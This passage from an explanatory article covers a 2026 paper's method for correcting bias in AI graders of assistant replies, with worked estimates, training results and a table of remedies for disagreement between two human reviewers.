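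CNA compares the update to Anthropic's constitution. Thezvi sees more of a difference, because OpenAI's document still consists of rules for action, while Anthropic's emphasises character.

#### Correcting a biased grader

AI graders also have unwritten preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three that earlier research found: graders tend to favour longer answers, the answer shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves. The resulting errors don't cancel out, because every verdict comes from the same grader. Adding a few human verdicts doesn't remove the bias either, because the AI verdicts far outnumber them.

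Xia and colleagues use the human verdicts to measure the bias and subtract it. Suppose the company wants to know how often people would prefer the warm reply to the curt one. An AI grader judges 10,000 pairs and prefers the warm reply in 66% of them. People and the grader both judge another 500 pairs, and people prefer the warm reply in 73% of these while the grader prefers it in 68%. The grader is therefore about 5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is

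66% − (68% − 73%) = 71%

The 500 human verdicts alone would give 73%, with a typical error of 2 points. If the grader and the people disagreed on only 5% of the 500 pairs, the corrected estimate would have a typical error of about 1.1 points. Getting that precision from people alone would take about 1,700 verdicts. But if they disagreed on 20% of the pairs and the overall difference was still 5 points, the corrected estimate would be no more precise than the 500 human verdicts alone. Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for training, where a company needs fewer human labels when its grader agrees with people more often.

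For training, the method makes the same subtraction in the loss. It first calculates the loss on all the AI verdicts. Then it measures how much the loss changes on the examples that people also judged when the human verdicts replace the AI ones, and corrects the total by that amount. If the human verdicts are about replies from a different model, the method gives more weight to the replies that the current model would be likely to write.

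In the main tests, the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset to imitate a bad grader, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the examples. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a model trained on this mixture with ordinary direct preference optimisation beat the reference replies 55% of the time, compared with 67% for the corrected method and 68% for a model trained entirely on correct labels. On summaries, the figures were 65%, 79% and 80%.

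Randomly reversing labels imitates bias poorly, because a grader that favors long answers is wrong in the same direction every time. A more realistic test used a small model as the grader and a larger one in place of human reviewers, and their labels matched on only 62% of pairs. Ordinary training on the mixture of their labels won 72% of comparisons, the corrected method won 79%, and training entirely on the larger model's labels won 84%. The main comparisons leave out a model trained only on the fifth of examples with correct labels, so it isn't clear how much the AI labels added.

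The support company should keep some human review even if an AI grader grades most of the replies. The human reviewers need to see the billing record, because the correction treats their verdicts as the truth. If they also like the reckless reply, the method will teach the assistant to send it.

### Which remedy suits Ana and Ben

Ana passed the curt reply and Ben failed it. Testing why they disagreed comes first, because several remedies would make their verdicts match without addressing the cause.

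| Why they differ | What to do | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| One of them slipped | Collect more verdicts, or weight them by confidence | A long meeting about one reply |
| Two rules conflict | Rank the rules, then have both judge again | Removing either reviewer |
| They read different versions | Judge the old examples again under the new version | Averaging old and new verdicts |
| Ben's standard has shifted | Decide whether the new standard is right, write it down and recheck his early verdicts | Holding Ben to his early verdicts for the sake of consistency |
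| Ana clicked at random or used a chatbot | Remove her verdicts and have someone else review those replies | Reversing her labels |
| Ana picks worse replies on purpose | Remove her, and check everything she has reviewed | Trusting her because her verdicts are consistent |
| They want different things | Keep both verdicts, and let the assistant adapt to the customer | Treating the minority as mistaken |

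An AI grader would give the same verdict on the curt reply in all seven cases. That helps if the company has already decided what it wants, but otherwise the grader's interpretation of the guideline will settle the question.

If Ana still thinks a clear refund date is reassuring enough after the manager has ranked the rules, more training won't change her mind, and a reliability score would penalize her for disagreeing. Once customers with double charges have their money back, the company could ask them which reply they found more reassuring. If it can't wait that long, the manager has to choose, and should record Ana's verdict as a minority view so that nobody later removes it as an error.
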